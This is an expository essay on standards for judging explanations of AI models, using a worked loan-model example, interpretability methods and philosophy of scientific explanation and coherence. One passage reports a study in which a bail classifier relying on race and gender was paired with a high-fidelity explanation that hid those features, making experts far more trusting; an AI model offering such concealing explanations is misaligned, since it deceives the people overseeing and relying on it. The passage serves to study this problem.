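# What makes an explanation of an AI model good: coherence, simplicity, causal correctness or correlation

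## The four standards and a worked example

An explanation of an AI model is an account of why the model produced a certain output. A neural network, the kind of program behind chatbots and image classifiers, is a very long list of numbers that an automatic training procedure adjusts until the outputs are right. Nobody writes down the steps it follows, and even its builders cannot tell from the numbers why an input led to a particular output. Lenders, doctors, courts and safety researchers therefore work with explanations far shorter than the model. Some come from software that compares inputs with outputs, and others from measurements inside the network. Language models also write explanations of their own answers on request.

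Different methods can give conflicting accounts of the same output, and people disagree about what a good account must do. Some want coherence, which is how well the parts of an explanation fit together and fit what the reader already believes. Others want simplicity, which is how little an explanation assumes or how briefly it can be stated. There are several measures of simplicity, and they can give different results. A more demanding standard is causal correctness, which requires that changing the factors an explanation cites changes the output as the explanation predicts. The most permissive standard is correlation, which requires only that the cited factors vary with the output, even if nothing shows that they produce it.

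*Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) reviews 362 publications on evaluating explanations and sorts their tests under seven headings, including parsimony, plausibility, fidelity and consistency. It also discusses an older scheme with twelve. Some of the extra headings in these longer lists, such as efficiency, have little to do with whether anyone should believe an explanation. The four standards above are relevant to that question, but the best explanation by one standard may not be the best by another.

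All four standards apply to explanations of the model's output, not of the world outside the model. The two are easy to confuse, so Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use separate symbols for a person's true features and the inputs given to the algorithm. A loan applicant, for example, has an actual income and a number in the income box of her form, and only the number can affect the model. Whether low earners default more often is a question about borrowers. If a lender's model refused people because of their shoe size, shoe size would be the right explanation of the refusals, even though it would be a very poor explanation of default.

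### One loan model, four explanations

In this example, a lender's model refuses applicants if their income is under 30,000, or if their income is under 40,000 and their debt is over 20,000. Nothing else affects the decision. The model refuses 350 out of 1,000 applicants. Of these, 300 earn under 30,000, and the other 50 earn between 30,000 and 40,000 and owe more than 20,000. The applicants have never seen the rule, and four people offer to explain it to them.

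| Explanation of a refusal | Decisions matched | Conditions to state | Result of changing what it cites |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full rule | 1,000 of 1,000 | Three | Decisions change exactly as predicted |
| "Income under 30,000" | 950 of 1,000 | One | As predicted if debt is 20,000 or less; otherwise wrong for incomes from 30,000 up to 40,000 |
| "Lives in district N" | 930 of 1,000 | One | No decision changes |
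| A story about job history and savings | No count: the text follows each refusal | A paragraph | No decision changes |

The income explanation agrees with the model on 95% of applicants. It is wrong only about the 50 people whom the model refuses under the second condition. The district explanation wrongly predicts refusal for 20 people, because District N has 320 applicants and the model refuses 300 of them. It also misses 50 refused applicants who live elsewhere, which makes 70 errors in total, or 93% agreement.

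Income and district match the model's decisions almost equally well, and they are equally simple, at least if one counts conditions. A quick experiment separates them. If we change the district on every form and run the model again, the same 350 people get refusals, whereas changing the incomes changes the decisions.

The income explanation is shorter than the full rule because it leaves out two conditions, but it gets 50 decisions wrong. It tells an applicant with an income of 22,000 and no debt everything she needs to know. But it is useless to someone who earns 35,000 and has a debt of 25,000, because it wrongly predicts that he got the loan. Causal correctness therefore comes in degrees, and an average over all applicants can hide which of them the errors affect.

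The district explanation is still true as a statistic. The model refuses 94% of applicants from N and 7% of the rest, and someone worried about fairness may care about that gap. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) separates several senses in which an input can matter: it can be associated with the outcome, improve a prediction, change the model's function, or cause the outcome. Its definition for the model's function is strict. A model *f* does not depend on input *j* if there is a function *g* of the other inputs alone such that *f*(*x*) = *g*(*x* without *x*ⱼ) for every *x*. By this definition, the model does not depend on the district at all. However, its decisions are not statistically independent of the district, as the fairness criterion known as demographic parity requires. Whether the district improves a prediction depends on what else one knows. It helps a good deal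 if incomes and debts are unknown, but adds nothing once they are known. *Null importance* treats these senses as different questions, not as a single quantity that some methods measure better than others.

The correlation between district and loan decisions can weaken when the population changes, even if the model stays the same. Suppose 200 people earning over 40,000 move into a new development in district N and apply for loans. The model approves them all. The district explanation now matches 930 of 1,200 decisions, or 77.5%, because address is less closely linked to income than before. The income explanation's match rate rises to about 96%.

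*How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2019) describes an experiment with an explanation very close to the district one. The researchers built a classifier for bail decisions that used race and gender, then generated an explanation of it that left both out and cited respectable factors such as earlier jail terms and failures to appear in court. Such a substitute can work whenever the remaining inputs carry enough information to reconstruct the missing ones. The paper proves that an explanation can have perfect fidelity, meaning that it reproduces all the model's outputs, and still leave out the features that would make people distrust the model. Experts in law and criminal justice were 9.8 times more likely to trust the classifier after seeing the misleading explanation than after seeing the classifier's own rules.

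### Faithfulness and plausibility

The fourth explanation in the table is roughly that the applicant has changed jobs three times in two years and has almost no savings, so her earnings may stop at any moment and she would have nothing to fall back on. The model uses neither job history nor savings. The explanation is still coherent, and it fits what most people believe about lending, arguably better than the real rule does, because the rule gives thresholds without reasons.

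Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to the person reading it, and faithfulness is how accurately it describes how the model produced its output. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) drew the distinction that later work has followed, though they credit the definitions to earlier papers by Herman and by Wiegreffe and Pinter. They complained that researchers kept measuring one and reporting it as the other. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may be worse for the defendant than any other combination of plausibility and faithfulness.

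Jacovi and Goldberg concluded that human opinion should play no part in testing faithfulness. If people could tell by looking whether an explanation matched the model's workings, they would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Better decisions by users are also weak evidence of faithfulness. In Jacovi and Goldberg's hypothetical example, a system highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works. This kind of usefulness is called utility, which Sun (2026) defines in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* as whether an explanation helps people achieve their goal. Sun counts utility as a dimension of quality alongside faithfulness and plausibility.

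An odd-looking explanation is no easier to judge by eye than a smooth one. An applicant shown the explanation "lives in district N" might conclude that the lender discriminates by address, or that the explanation is bad. Dembinsky and colleagues point out that people cannot reliably tell a flawed model from a flawed explanation of a sound model.

Coherence and simplicity tend to make an explanation more plausible, but whether they also make it more likely to be faithful is disputed. Causal correctness is directly relevant to faithfulness, because a factor that makes no difference to the output cannot have helped produce it. No explanation of a large model is likely to be perfectly faithful, since any explanation short enough to read leaves something out. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore asked for a graded measure that could count an explanation as faithful enough for some inputs or tasks.

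### Three levels of question

The comparison of income and district depended on the difference between observing the model and intervening on it. Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, sorts causal questions into three levels, which he calls seeing, doing and imagining.

Seeing means observing which things occur together. For example, sales records are enough to establish that shoppers who buy toothpaste are more likely to buy floss. Pearl writes P(*y* | *x*) for the probability of *y* given that we have observed *x*. In the loan example, P(refused | lives in N) is 300/320, or 94%.

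Doing concerns what happens if someone changes something, written P(*y* | do(*x*)). If we put district N on all 1,000 forms, the model refuses 350 people, so P(refused | do(district = N)) is 35%. The figure is the same for any other district. Setting everyone's debt to zero lowers refusals to 300, and setting everyone's income to 50,000 lowers them to zero.

Imagining means working out what would have happened in one particular case, given what did happen. For example, suppose the model refused an applicant with an income of 28,000 and a debt of 25,000. The short explanation, "income under 30,000", implies that she would have got the loan with an income of 32,000. The full rule shows that she would not, because her debt would have led to refusal under the second condition. An experiment that raised everybody's income by 4,000 would show the new overall refusal rate, but not whether she would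 have got the loan.

Pearl's central point is that evidence from a lower level cannot, by itself, answer a question from a higher one. In the loan example, a prejudiced lender could produce the same counts of refusals by district as the model by refusing everyone from district N except 20 favoured applicants, and also refusing 50 people from elsewhere. An investigator could not tell this lender from the model by collecting more of these counts, but could do so quickly by changing the district on a few forms and comparing the decisions.

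The third level is especially hard in medicine, since nobody can give a patient a drug and also see how the same patient would have fared without it. With a computer program, one can observe the alternative directly by changing the inputs and looking at the output, as *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (2020) notes. Counterfactual explanations rely on this to state how the input would have had to differ for the decision to differ. The standard example, from *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), is an applicant who was refused a loan on an income of £30,000 and would have received it on £45,000.

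Such a statement can be true and still mislead. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes a 32-year-old with an income of $50,000 and a balance of $4,000. A bank advises her to raise her balance to $14,000, so she plans to earn an extra $5,000 a year and save it for two years. Her plan assumes that a balance above $14,000 would also be enough, and that being 34 with a higher income will not count against her. Either assumption can fail with some common kinds of model, and she can't tell from the explanation whether it does.

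The applicant with an income of 28,000 and a debt of 25,000 could receive two true counterfactuals of very different quality. "Had your income been 40,000" holds at any higher income and any level of debt, but "Had your income been 30,000 and your debt 20,000" fails if she borrows one unit more.

### Looking inside a network

The loan rule can be stated in one sentence. Suppose the lender replaces it with a neural network that makes the same decisions. Researchers have tools for examining the inside of the network, and the same three levels apply to what they find.

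Activations are the numbers a network computes while it processes one input, here one applicant's form. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property off those activations, in this case where the applicant lives. A successful probe shows that the activations contain this information, but not that the network uses it. Because refusals and district N overlap so heavily, a probe that detected only the coming decision, and guessed "N" for every refusal, would get the district right for 930 of the 1,000 applicants.

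An intervention is a deliberate change to an input or an activation, made to see how it affects the output. Researchers may set an activation to zero, or replace it with one from a run on a different input, which is called activation patching. A circuit is a part of a network said to carry out a given behaviour. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe it as part of the network's full wiring diagram, with components as nodes and information flow as edges.

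Single units in a network often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to use in an explanation. A sparse autoencoder is a second network meant to avoid this problem by representing the first network's activations as combinations of a few items from a large learned dictionary. Ideally each item, or feature, stands for one recognisable concept. Barez and colleagues caution that many features may be illusory or play no causal part.

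*Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) explains what each level of evidence supports, using the example of a language model that refuses harmful requests. If a probe predicts refusals from a layer's activations, we can conclude that refusal is decodable from that layer. If replacing the activations changes how often the model refuses, we can conclude that this intervention has that effect on the prompts tested, though other parts of the network might do the same job. The third level concerns which internal change would have stopped a particular prompt that got past the model's defences. The paper considers such claims mostly unverifiable at present. It is easy to rerun the loan rule with one number changed because only three comparisons determine its result, whereas changing an activation in a large network also disturbs how the rest of the network processes it.

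Joshi and colleagues also checked how well researchers keep to these limits. In their pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers on model internals, about half the claims could be read as asserting more than the method had established. They attribute this more to unsettled vocabulary than to unreliable findings. In a typical case, a paper reports a probing result with a verb that suggests the model uses what the probe found.

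## Philosophical arguments over whether explaining requires causes

For much of the twentieth century, the leading view in the philosophy of science was that we explain things by citing laws of nature, and that the laws already cover any causes worth mentioning. This view appealed partly because many empiricists, who wanted scientific concepts tied to what people can observe and test, thought the idea of a cause too unclear to build a theory on, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* recounts. They hoped to analyse causation in terms of regularities.

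### Deriving an event from laws

The classic statement of this view is *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (Hempel and Oppenheim, 1948). One of its examples is a mercury thermometer plunged into hot water. The column drops briefly, then rises quickly. The heat reaches the glass first, so the tube expands and leaves the mercury more room. Then the mercury warms up and expands much more than the glass did. This account contains particular facts, such as the tube being glass and the water being hot, and general laws about how glass and mercury expand and how slowly glass conducts heat. Together, the facts and laws entail that the column will drop and then rise.

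Hempel and Oppenheim proposed a single pattern for explanations that rest on exceptionless laws, setting aside those that rest on statistical laws. In this pattern, now known as the deductive-nomological model ("nomological" means roughly "lawful"), we explain an event by deducing a description of it from general laws and statements of conditions. The deduction must need at least one of the laws, and the premises must be true and, at least in principle, testable.

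On this model, an explanation and a prediction are the same argument and differ only in whether the event has already happened. Hempel and Oppenheim therefore held that a tyre bursting at high speed is an incomplete explanation of why a car overturned, since nobody could have predicted the accident from the burst tyre alone.

Hempel and Oppenheim were willing to call their explanations causal, but they meant only that whenever conditions like C₁ to Cₖ occur, an event of the same kind follows. If causation is only this, then any explanation that fits their deductive-nomological model names the causes. However, many arguments fit the model without explaining anything.

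### The flagpole, the barometer and the hexed salt

When the sun is 30 degrees above the horizon, a flagpole 10 metres high casts a shadow of 10 / tan 30°, or about 17.3 metres, because light travels in straight lines. That is a good explanation of the shadow's length. The same law also lets us calculate the pole's height from the shadow's length and the sun's angle, as 17.3 × tan 30°, or 10 metres. The premises are true and the logic is valid, yet hardly anyone would accept that the pole is 10 metres high because of its shadow. Salmon, in *The Second Decade (1958-67)*, credits the example to Sylvain Bromberger and gives the obvious diagnosis that the pole causes the shadow, not the other way round.

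Bromberger himself tried to get the direction of explanation right without mentioning causes. On Earth, a pendulum with a one-metre string has a period of about two seconds, and one can deduce either figure from the other. Bromberger proposed that a why-question asks about a departure from a general rule, and that adding a true "unless" clause to the rule gives the answer. It is true that no pendulum has a two-second period unless its string is one metre long, so on this account the length explains the period. But "no pendulum has a one-metre string unless it has a two-second period" is false, because a pendulum hanging still can have a one-metre string, so the period does not explain the length. Salmon reports that Paul Teller later showed that the proposal fails even for the kinds of case it was meant to cover.

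Another possible repair is to require that the conditions come before the event. Without this rule, an astronomer could "explain" a lunar eclipse by deducing it from the positions of the sun, earth and moon a week afterwards. Hempel considered the rule but declined to add it, and it would not solve the barometer problem anyway. Suppose it is a law that a storm follows whenever a barometer reading drops sharply. The drop comes first, and we can deduce the storm from it, but it doesn't explain the storm, because atmospheric conditions produce both. Sailors before Newton could similarly predict the tides from the position and phase of the moon. By Hempel and Oppenheim's standard they could also explain the tides, though Salmon points out that they did not claim to.

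A different fault is an irrelevant premise, which leaves an argument valid but ruins it as an explanation. In Henry Kyburg's hexed salt example, a witch casts a dissolving spell on some table salt, and the salt dissolves in water. All hexed table salt dissolves in water, so the deduction is valid, and the spell comes before the dissolving. But unhexed salt dissolves just as well. Salmon (1971), in *Statistical Explanation*, takes up this example and adds a man who avoids pregnancy by taking his wife's birth control pills.

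The only evidence in all these cases is that readers agree about what explains what. Defenders of the model could insist that the shadow explains the pole's height, and no experiment would refute them. But they would have to say the same about the barometer and the spell, and "explain" would then mean little more than "deduce".

### Statistical relevance and screening off

Salmon's first remedy was to stop treating explanations as arguments. What matters, he proposed, is whether a factor makes a difference to the probability of the outcome. Let *A* be the class of cases we are asking about, *B* the outcome and *C* the factor. Then *C* is statistically relevant to *B* within *A* if

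P(*B* | *A* and *C*) ≠ P(*B* | *A*).

Table salt dissolves with probability 1 whether or not it is hexed, so the spell is irrelevant. The same test shows that birth control pills are irrelevant to whether a man becomes pregnant.

In this model, a full explanation divides the cases into groups until no further factor changes the probability of the outcome within any group. It then gives the probability for each group and identifies the group the case belongs to. Suppose penicillin speeds recovery from a strep infection unless the strain is resistant, and nothing else affects recovery. Patients then fall into two groups: treated patients with a non-resistant strain, and everyone else.

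In Salmon's account, an explanation doesn't have to make an event highly probable. Paresis, a late complication of syphilis, develops only in people with untreated latent syphilis, and in only a small percentage of them. Hempel's account of statistical explanation required a high probability, so it could not use the syphilis to explain the paresis, whereas Salmon's could. Salmon also accepted a much odder consequence. In a game that uses two crooked coins equally often, one coin lands heads 90% of the time and the other 10%. If the second coin lands heads, then on Salmon's account citing that coin explains the result, even though it lowers the probability of heads from 50% to 10%. Many people find this hard to accept, which is awkward for a theory whose main support was that it fitted people's judgements better than Hempel's.

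The barometer is harder for Salmon than the salt, because a falling barometer really does raise the probability of a storm. His answer was a relation called screening off. Here are some invented figures for 1,000 days:

| Atmospheric pressure | Barometer reading | Days | Days with a storm | Share with a storm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | Drops | 90 | 72 | 80% |
| Falls | Steady | 10 | 8 | 80% |
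| Steady | Drops | 10 | 1 | 10% |
| Steady | Steady | 890 | 89 | 10% |

Storms come on 170 of the 1,000 days, or 17%. They come on 73 of the 100 days when the barometer drops, or 73%, so the barometer is relevant. But once we know that the pressure has fallen, the chance of a storm is 80% whatever the barometer does. The pressure screens off the barometer from the storm. The reverse doesn't hold: if we know only that the barometer has dropped, learning that the pressure has fallen too moves the chance from 73% to 80%. In general, *D* screens off *C* from *B* within *A* if

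P(*B* | *A* and *C* and *D*) = P(*B* | *A* and *D*) ≠ P(*B* | *A* and *C*).

Salmon's rule was that a factor loses its explanatory value when another factor screens it off. A barometer can malfunction, or graduate students can tamper with the air pressure in the house, so the widespread fall in pressure explains a storm better than the barometer reading does. In 1971 he thought this rule handled the barometer case without any separate notion of cause.

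### Why relevance was not enough

Statistical relevance doesn't fully capture causation, because different causal arrangements can produce the same probabilities. The figures in the table fit a world in which falling pressure affects both the barometer and the weather, but they fit equally well a world in which barometers lower the pressure, which then brings storms. In both worlds, the pressure screens off the barometer from the storm. We reject the second arrangement because of what we know about barometers, which the table doesn't include. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the claim that relevance relations fully capture causal ones "clearly false".

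Some common causes also don't screen off their effects. Salmon (1978), in *Why Ask, "Why?"?*, describes a high-energy photon striking an electron. Suppose the photon has a 0.1 probability of coming away with a certain lower energy, and the electron has a 0.1 probability of coming away with the rest. If the collision screened off one result from the other, the probability of both would be 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.01. It is 0.1, because energy is conserved and each result occurs only with the other. Anyone who looked for common causes by checking for screening off would miss this one.

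By then Salmon had also changed his mind about the role of statistics in explanation. His example was a group of 2,235 soldiers who had watched an atomic bomb test at close range in 1957. Eight had developed leukaemia, which was more than normal. Being near the blast is statistically relevant to leukaemia, but Salmon now thought that this relevance itself needed explaining. The explanation is that radiation travelled from the bomb to the soldiers and damaged their cells. Looking back in *The Fourth Decade (1978-87)*, Salmon wrote that relevance relations have no explanatory force of their own and matter only as evidence of causal relations.

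He therefore needed an account of what a causal process is, and borrowed Hans Reichenbach's idea that a causal process can carry a mark. If a car scrapes a wall, the dent stays with the car as it moves on, whereas the car's shadow may bend as it crosses the wall but then returns to its earlier shape. This test separates real processes from shadows fairly well, but it doesn't identify which features of a process matter. If the witch casts her spell by touching the salt with a wand, the contact is physical but has nothing to do with why the salt dissolves.

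### Woodward's interventions

In *Making Things Happen* (2003), James Woodward starts from the idea that people often want causal knowledge so that they can change things. He argues that an explanation should tell us how the outcome would have been different if the factors it cites had been different. To find out, we imagine intervening on those factors, which in Pearl's terms is the move from seeing to doing.

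Woodward sets four strict conditions for an intervention that tests whether a factor *X* affects an outcome *Y*. The intervention must cause the change in *X* and override whatever normally determines *X*. It must not affect *Y* by any route that bypasses *X*. It must also be statistically independent of any other cause of *Y* that acts by a route bypassing *X*.

A doctor testing penicillin on strep patients could break several of these rules. If the untreated patients can buy penicillin elsewhere, she doesn't fully control who takes it. If she also sends the treated patients to bed, rest may cure them instead of the drug. If she picks the healthiest patients for treatment, they might have recovered quickly anyway. She would come much closer to meeting Woodward's requirements if she tossed a coin to decide who gets the drug and treated everyone alike in other respects.

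The old counterexamples are no longer a problem. If someone pushes the barometer needle down by hand every day, storms still occur on 170 days out of 1,000. Cutting the flagpole down to 5 metres halves the shadow, but shortening the shadow by shining a lamp on its far end doesn't shorten the pole. Salt dissolves without the spell, and casting the spell on sand doesn't make it dissolve.

Woodward's theory also does not require strict laws. Michael Scriven objected to Hempel that "my knee hit the desk" can explain why an inkwell tipped over, although nobody can state a law about knees and inkwells. Hempel replied that the explanation tacitly claims that some such law exists. Woodward requires only that the inkwell would not have tipped over if the knee had not hit the desk. This suits biology and economics, where useful generalisations nearly always have exceptions. Under Mendel's law of segregation,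 for example, each of an organism's two versions of a gene has an even chance of ending up in a given sperm or egg cell, but some genes end up in more than half of these cells.

An obvious objection is that the theory is circular, because it explains causation in terms of interventions and then defines interventions in terms of causes. The early empiricists would have rejected it for that reason. Woodward admits that he hasn't reduced causation to anything else, but denies that the circle is vicious. A doctor who assigns penicillin by coin toss can know that the toss determines who gets it without knowing whether penicillin works. The theory also covers interventions nobody can carry out, such as moving the moon. It requires only a definite answer to what would happen to the tides if something moved the moon, and Newton's physics provides one.

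### Explanations without causes

None of this shows that every explanation is causal. Hempel thought some were not, and one of his examples of a non-causal law was the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, which relates the pressure, volume, temperature and amount of a gas but does not identify which of these causes the others to change. Salmon thought this too permissive, because the law lets us deduce how much air somebody blew into an air mattress from its present size, pressure and temperature. The present pressure would then help explain the earlier blowing, which is the same problem as in the flagpole example. He thought the gas law explained little until physicists explained the law itself by the motion of molecules.

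Other explanations are harder to analyze causally. Peter Railton argued that some explanations are structural, such as those using the Pauli exclusion principle, under which no two electrons in an atom can be in the same state. The principle explains why the third electron in a lithium atom occupies a higher energy level than the first two, but it isn't a force that pushes the electron there. Salmon still suspected that many of Railton's cases had a causal analysis, but he was far from confident that all of them did, and he singled out the exclusion principle as a particularly clear difficulty.

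Mathematics provides perhaps the clearest examples of explanations without causes. In one from Marc Lange, a mother tries to share 23 strawberries equally among her three children without cutting any, and fails because 23 isn't divisible by three. How she moved the strawberries around doesn't matter, and no change in the laws of physics would have helped her.

A causal theorist can reply that one can intervene on the number of strawberries, since the mother would have succeeded with 24. That seems right, but much of the explanation is still arithmetic, which isn't a cause. Carl Craver and Mark Povich made a more damaging reply by reversing the example. If another mother does share her strawberries equally among three children, the same arithmetic implies that she didn't have 23. But the equal sharing doesn't explain why she didn't, which presumably depends on how many she picked. Arithmetic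 alone, like the geometry of the flagpole, doesn't determine which fact explains the other.

Woodward did not insist on causes in every case either. Some physicists have argued that planets have stable orbits only because space has three dimensions. We can calculate what would happen with four, but an intervention that adds a dimension makes little sense. Woodward was willing to count this as an explanation because it still shows how things would have differed. This is a sizeable concession, but it doesn't mean that a barometer reading explains a storm, since the storm has ordinary causes and the barometer isn't one of them.

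### Explanation as an answer to a question

In *The Scientific Image* (1980), Bas van Fraassen raised a more fundamental challenge, arguing that philosophers had wrongly treated explanation as a relation between only a theory and a fact. He called it "a three-term relation between theory, fact, and context". In his view, an explanation answers a why-question, and the context determines what that question is.

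In van Fraassen's account, context determines what a why-question asks. It supplies a set of alternatives, so that "Why is this conductor warped?" may mean "Why this one and not that one?" or "Why is it warped now when it used to be straight?" It also determines what sort of answer is relevant. An engineer may want to know what bent the conductor, while a visitor to the power station may want to know what the bent shape is for. A good answer must be true, favour the actual outcome over the alternatives, and compare well with rival answers, a comparison that partly uses screening off. The account does not require the answer to cite a cause.

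He illustrated this with a story about a tower and its shadow. Ordinarily, the tower's height explains the shadow's length. But in the story, somebody designed the tower to cast a shadow of exactly that length, so the shadow seems to explain the height. If so, the one-way direction of explanation in the flagpole example comes from people's interests, not from nature.

Philip Kitcher and Salmon were not persuaded, and they seem to be right on this point. The builder's desire for a shadow of that length explains the tower's height. The desire came before the tower, and a different desire would have produced a different tower. The shadow itself does not explain the height, so the story contains two ordinary causal explanations, from desire to height and from height to shadow, and no reversal.

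They also objected that van Fraassen puts no limits on what can count as relevant. Someone could define a relation of "astral influence" and use it to explain the time of a person's death by the positions of the stars and planets. Van Fraassen can answer that current science recognises no such relation, so a request for a scientific explanation rules it out. But then, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, what counts as an explanation depends mostly on what current science accepts. This is little help when scientists agree that a theory is true but disagree about whether it explains something.

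A causal theorist can accept much of the rest, including that people's interests determine which conductor they are asking about and whether they want a cause or a purpose. But once someone has asked what bent the conductor, the answer does not depend on their interests.

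## Philosophical arguments over whether simplicity and coherence are signs of truth

People often have to choose between explanations when no experiment can decide. One common way is what philosophers call "inference to the best explanation", which means accepting the hypothesis that would, if true, explain the facts best. Gilbert Harman introduced the phrase in 1965. Elliott (2021) reports in *Inference to the best explanation and the new size elitism* that Harman thought judging which hypothesis is best presumably means preferring one that is simpler, is more plausible, explains more and is less ad hoc, meaning less patched to fit one awkward fact.

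Preferring a hypothesis for qualities such as simplicity and coherence is reasonable if these qualities make it more likely to be true. *A Brief Summary of Explanatory Virtues* (Zukerman, 2024) reports that van Fraassen treated consistency and fit with the data as bearing on truth, but simplicity, unification and explanatory power as pragmatic, meaning that they give us reasons to prefer a theory whether or not it is true.

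### Thagard's theory of coherence

Paul Thagard published a theory of explanatory coherence in 1989 and later revised it. Thagard (1997), in *Probabilistic Networks and Explanatory Coherence*, lists seven principles:

1. Symmetry: if A coheres with B, then B coheres equally with A.
2. Explanation: a hypothesis coheres with whatever it helps to explain, and hypotheses that explain something together cohere with each other. The more hypotheses the explanation needs, the weaker these links are.
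3. Analogy: similar hypotheses that explain similar facts cohere.
4. Data priority: reports of observations have some acceptability of their own.
5. Contradiction: contradictory claims "incohere", or resist being held together.
6. Competition: two hypotheses that explain the same fact also incohere, unless one helps explain the other or they explain something jointly.
7. Acceptability: a claim's acceptability depends on how well it coheres with the rest, and a hypothesis loses acceptability if it explains only a little of the relevant evidence and much of the rest remains unexplained.

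The competition principle applies even to explanations that could both be true. A meteorite and a fall in sea level might each have helped kill the dinosaurs, but scientists generally treat them as competing explanations.

Thagard's program ECHO turns the principles into a network. Each claim has a score between −1 (rejected) and 1 (accepted), and all the claims start at zero. Positive links join claims that cohere and negative links join claims that incohere. A special evidence unit, with a score fixed at 1, supports the observations. At each step, the program multiplies every neighbour's score by the weight of its link and adds up the results to get a claim's net input, *n*. With Thagard's usual settings, the claim's score *s* then becomes

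0.95*s* + *n*(1 − *s*) if *n* is positive, or 0.95*s* + *n*(*s* + 1) if it is not.

Suppose the meteorite hypothesis explains both the extinction and a worldwide layer of the metal iridium, while the sea-level hypothesis explains only the extinction. The positive links have a weight of 0.04, and the negative link between the rivals has −0.06. After one step, the two observations each have a score of 0.04. After two steps, the meteorite hypothesis has a score of 0.0032 and its rival has 0.0016. Both scores rise until the meteorite hypothesis's score is high enough for the negative link to lower its rival's. The scores settle at about 0.51 for the meteorite and −0.17 for the fall in sea level, so ECHO accepts the first hypothesis and rejects the second.

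ECHO relies on the user to enter what explains what, rather than working it out itself. Thagard says that explaining is more than implying, and that a scientist who explained the motion of planets by general relativity plus today's baseball scores "would be laughed off the podium". But ECHO would accept the baseball scores if a user entered them. It would also accept a barometer reading as the explanation of a storm, so it can't settle the disputes about causation that defeated Hempel's account.

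### Coherence and probability

In 1994 Peter Klein and Ted Warfield argued that greater coherence does not make a set of claims more likely to be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* illustrates their argument with an animal called Tweety. Jane says that Tweety is a bird, and Carl says that Tweety can't fly. These two claims fit together badly until Rick adds that Tweety is a penguin. But the three claims together can't be more probable than the first two alone, since every flightless penguin is also a flightless bird.

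Tomoji Shogenji proposed a measure of coherence that makes the improvement exact:

P(*A* and *B*) / (P(*A*) × P(*B*)).

The ratio equals 1 if the two claims are independent, more than 1 if each makes the other more likely, and less than 1 if each makes the other less likely. For three claims, we divide the probability that all three are true by the product of their separate probabilities.

Suppose Tweety is one of 1,000 animals: 488 flying birds, 488 flightless animals that aren't birds, 12 bats, 10 penguins and 2 ostriches. Half are birds and half can't fly, but only 12 are birds that can't fly, so the measure for Jane's and Carl's claims is 0.012 / (0.5 × 0.5), or 0.048. Adding Rick's claim raises it to 0.01 / (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.01), or 4.

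| | "Bird" and "can't fly" | With "penguin" added |
|---|---|---|
| Shogenji's measure | 0.048 | 4 |
| Probability that all the claims are true, ignoring who made them | 1.2% | 1.0% |
| Probability that all the claims are true, given the reports | 11% | 50% |

The last row takes into account that somebody reported each claim, which Klein and Warfield left out. It assumes that the three speakers are independent and that each is ten times as likely to make a claim if it is true as if it is false. Three such people would rarely come up with "bird", "can't fly" and "penguin" by mistake, so a larger and more coherent set of claims can be more probable than a smaller one once we include the reports. Luc Bovens and Erik Olsson made this reply in 2002, with a different example.

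Coherentists have long based their arguments on agreement between independent sources. C. I. Lewis argued in 1946 that if several unreliable witnesses separately tell the same story, it is probably true, because they are unlikely to all invent the same falsehood. Laurence BonJour went further and claimed that this holds even if the witnesses have no credibility of their own.

The mathematics supports Lewis. Suppose a story has a 1% probability, and ten independent witnesses are each twice as likely to tell it if it is true as if it is false. Their agreement multiplies the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, which raises the probability to 91%. But if each witness is equally likely to tell the story whether it is true or false, their agreement leaves the probability at 1%. Michael Huemer and Olsson proved the general result.

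Poston (2021), in *Coherence & Confirmation*, accepts the proof but not the lesson usually drawn from it. One night he saw an odd shadow in his son's bedroom. Later the boy said something like "snake", and a few days after that the boy's sister said it too. Poston writes that none of these events alone made him think a snake was more likely, but together they led him to search the room, where he found one. He concludes that noticing coherence can make previously irrelevant reports relevant. Another reading is that each event raised the probability by too little for him to notice, in which case Lewis was right.

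A written explanation usually has only one source. The story about job history and savings in the loan example came from one person, so the agreement among its parts does not support its truth the way agreement among ten separate witnesses would.

Even with independent and fairly reliable sources, no measure of coherence can guarantee that the more coherent of two sets is the more probable. Bovens and Hartmann (2006), in *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, prove this with two sets of three claims:

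| | Set 1 | Set 2 |
|---|---|---|
| All three claims true | 5% | 5% |
| Exactly one false | 30% | 20% |
| Exactly two false | 10% | 70% |
| All three false | 55% | 5% |
| Probability of all three, given reports from good sources | 61% | 65% |
| Probability of all three, given reports from weaker sources | 17% | 15% |

The good sources are ten times as likely to report a claim if it is true than if it is false, and the weaker ones twice as likely. Good sources rarely make two mistakes at once, so the chance of a single false claim matters most, and Set 2 does better. With weaker sources, the 70% chance of two false claims counts heavily against Set 2. A measure that ranks Set 1 as more coherent therefore gives the wrong answer for good sources, and one that ranks Set 2 higher gives the wrong answer for weaker ones. Bovens and Hartmann think we should give up the assumption that we can always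 say which of two sets is more coherent. Olsson proved a similar result in 2005 for two witnesses who say the same thing.

These proofs rule out a guarantee, but coherence could still indicate truth more often than not. In *Why Coherence Matters*, Hartmann and Trpin (2023) tested this by generating random sets of two to seven claims and checking how well four measures of coherence separated the wholly true sets from the others. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the measures averaged between 0.55 and 0.75. This modest success depended on the simulation's requirement that a true piece of evidence support every claim. Hartmann and Trpin included that requirement because fairy tales are also highly coherent, though false.

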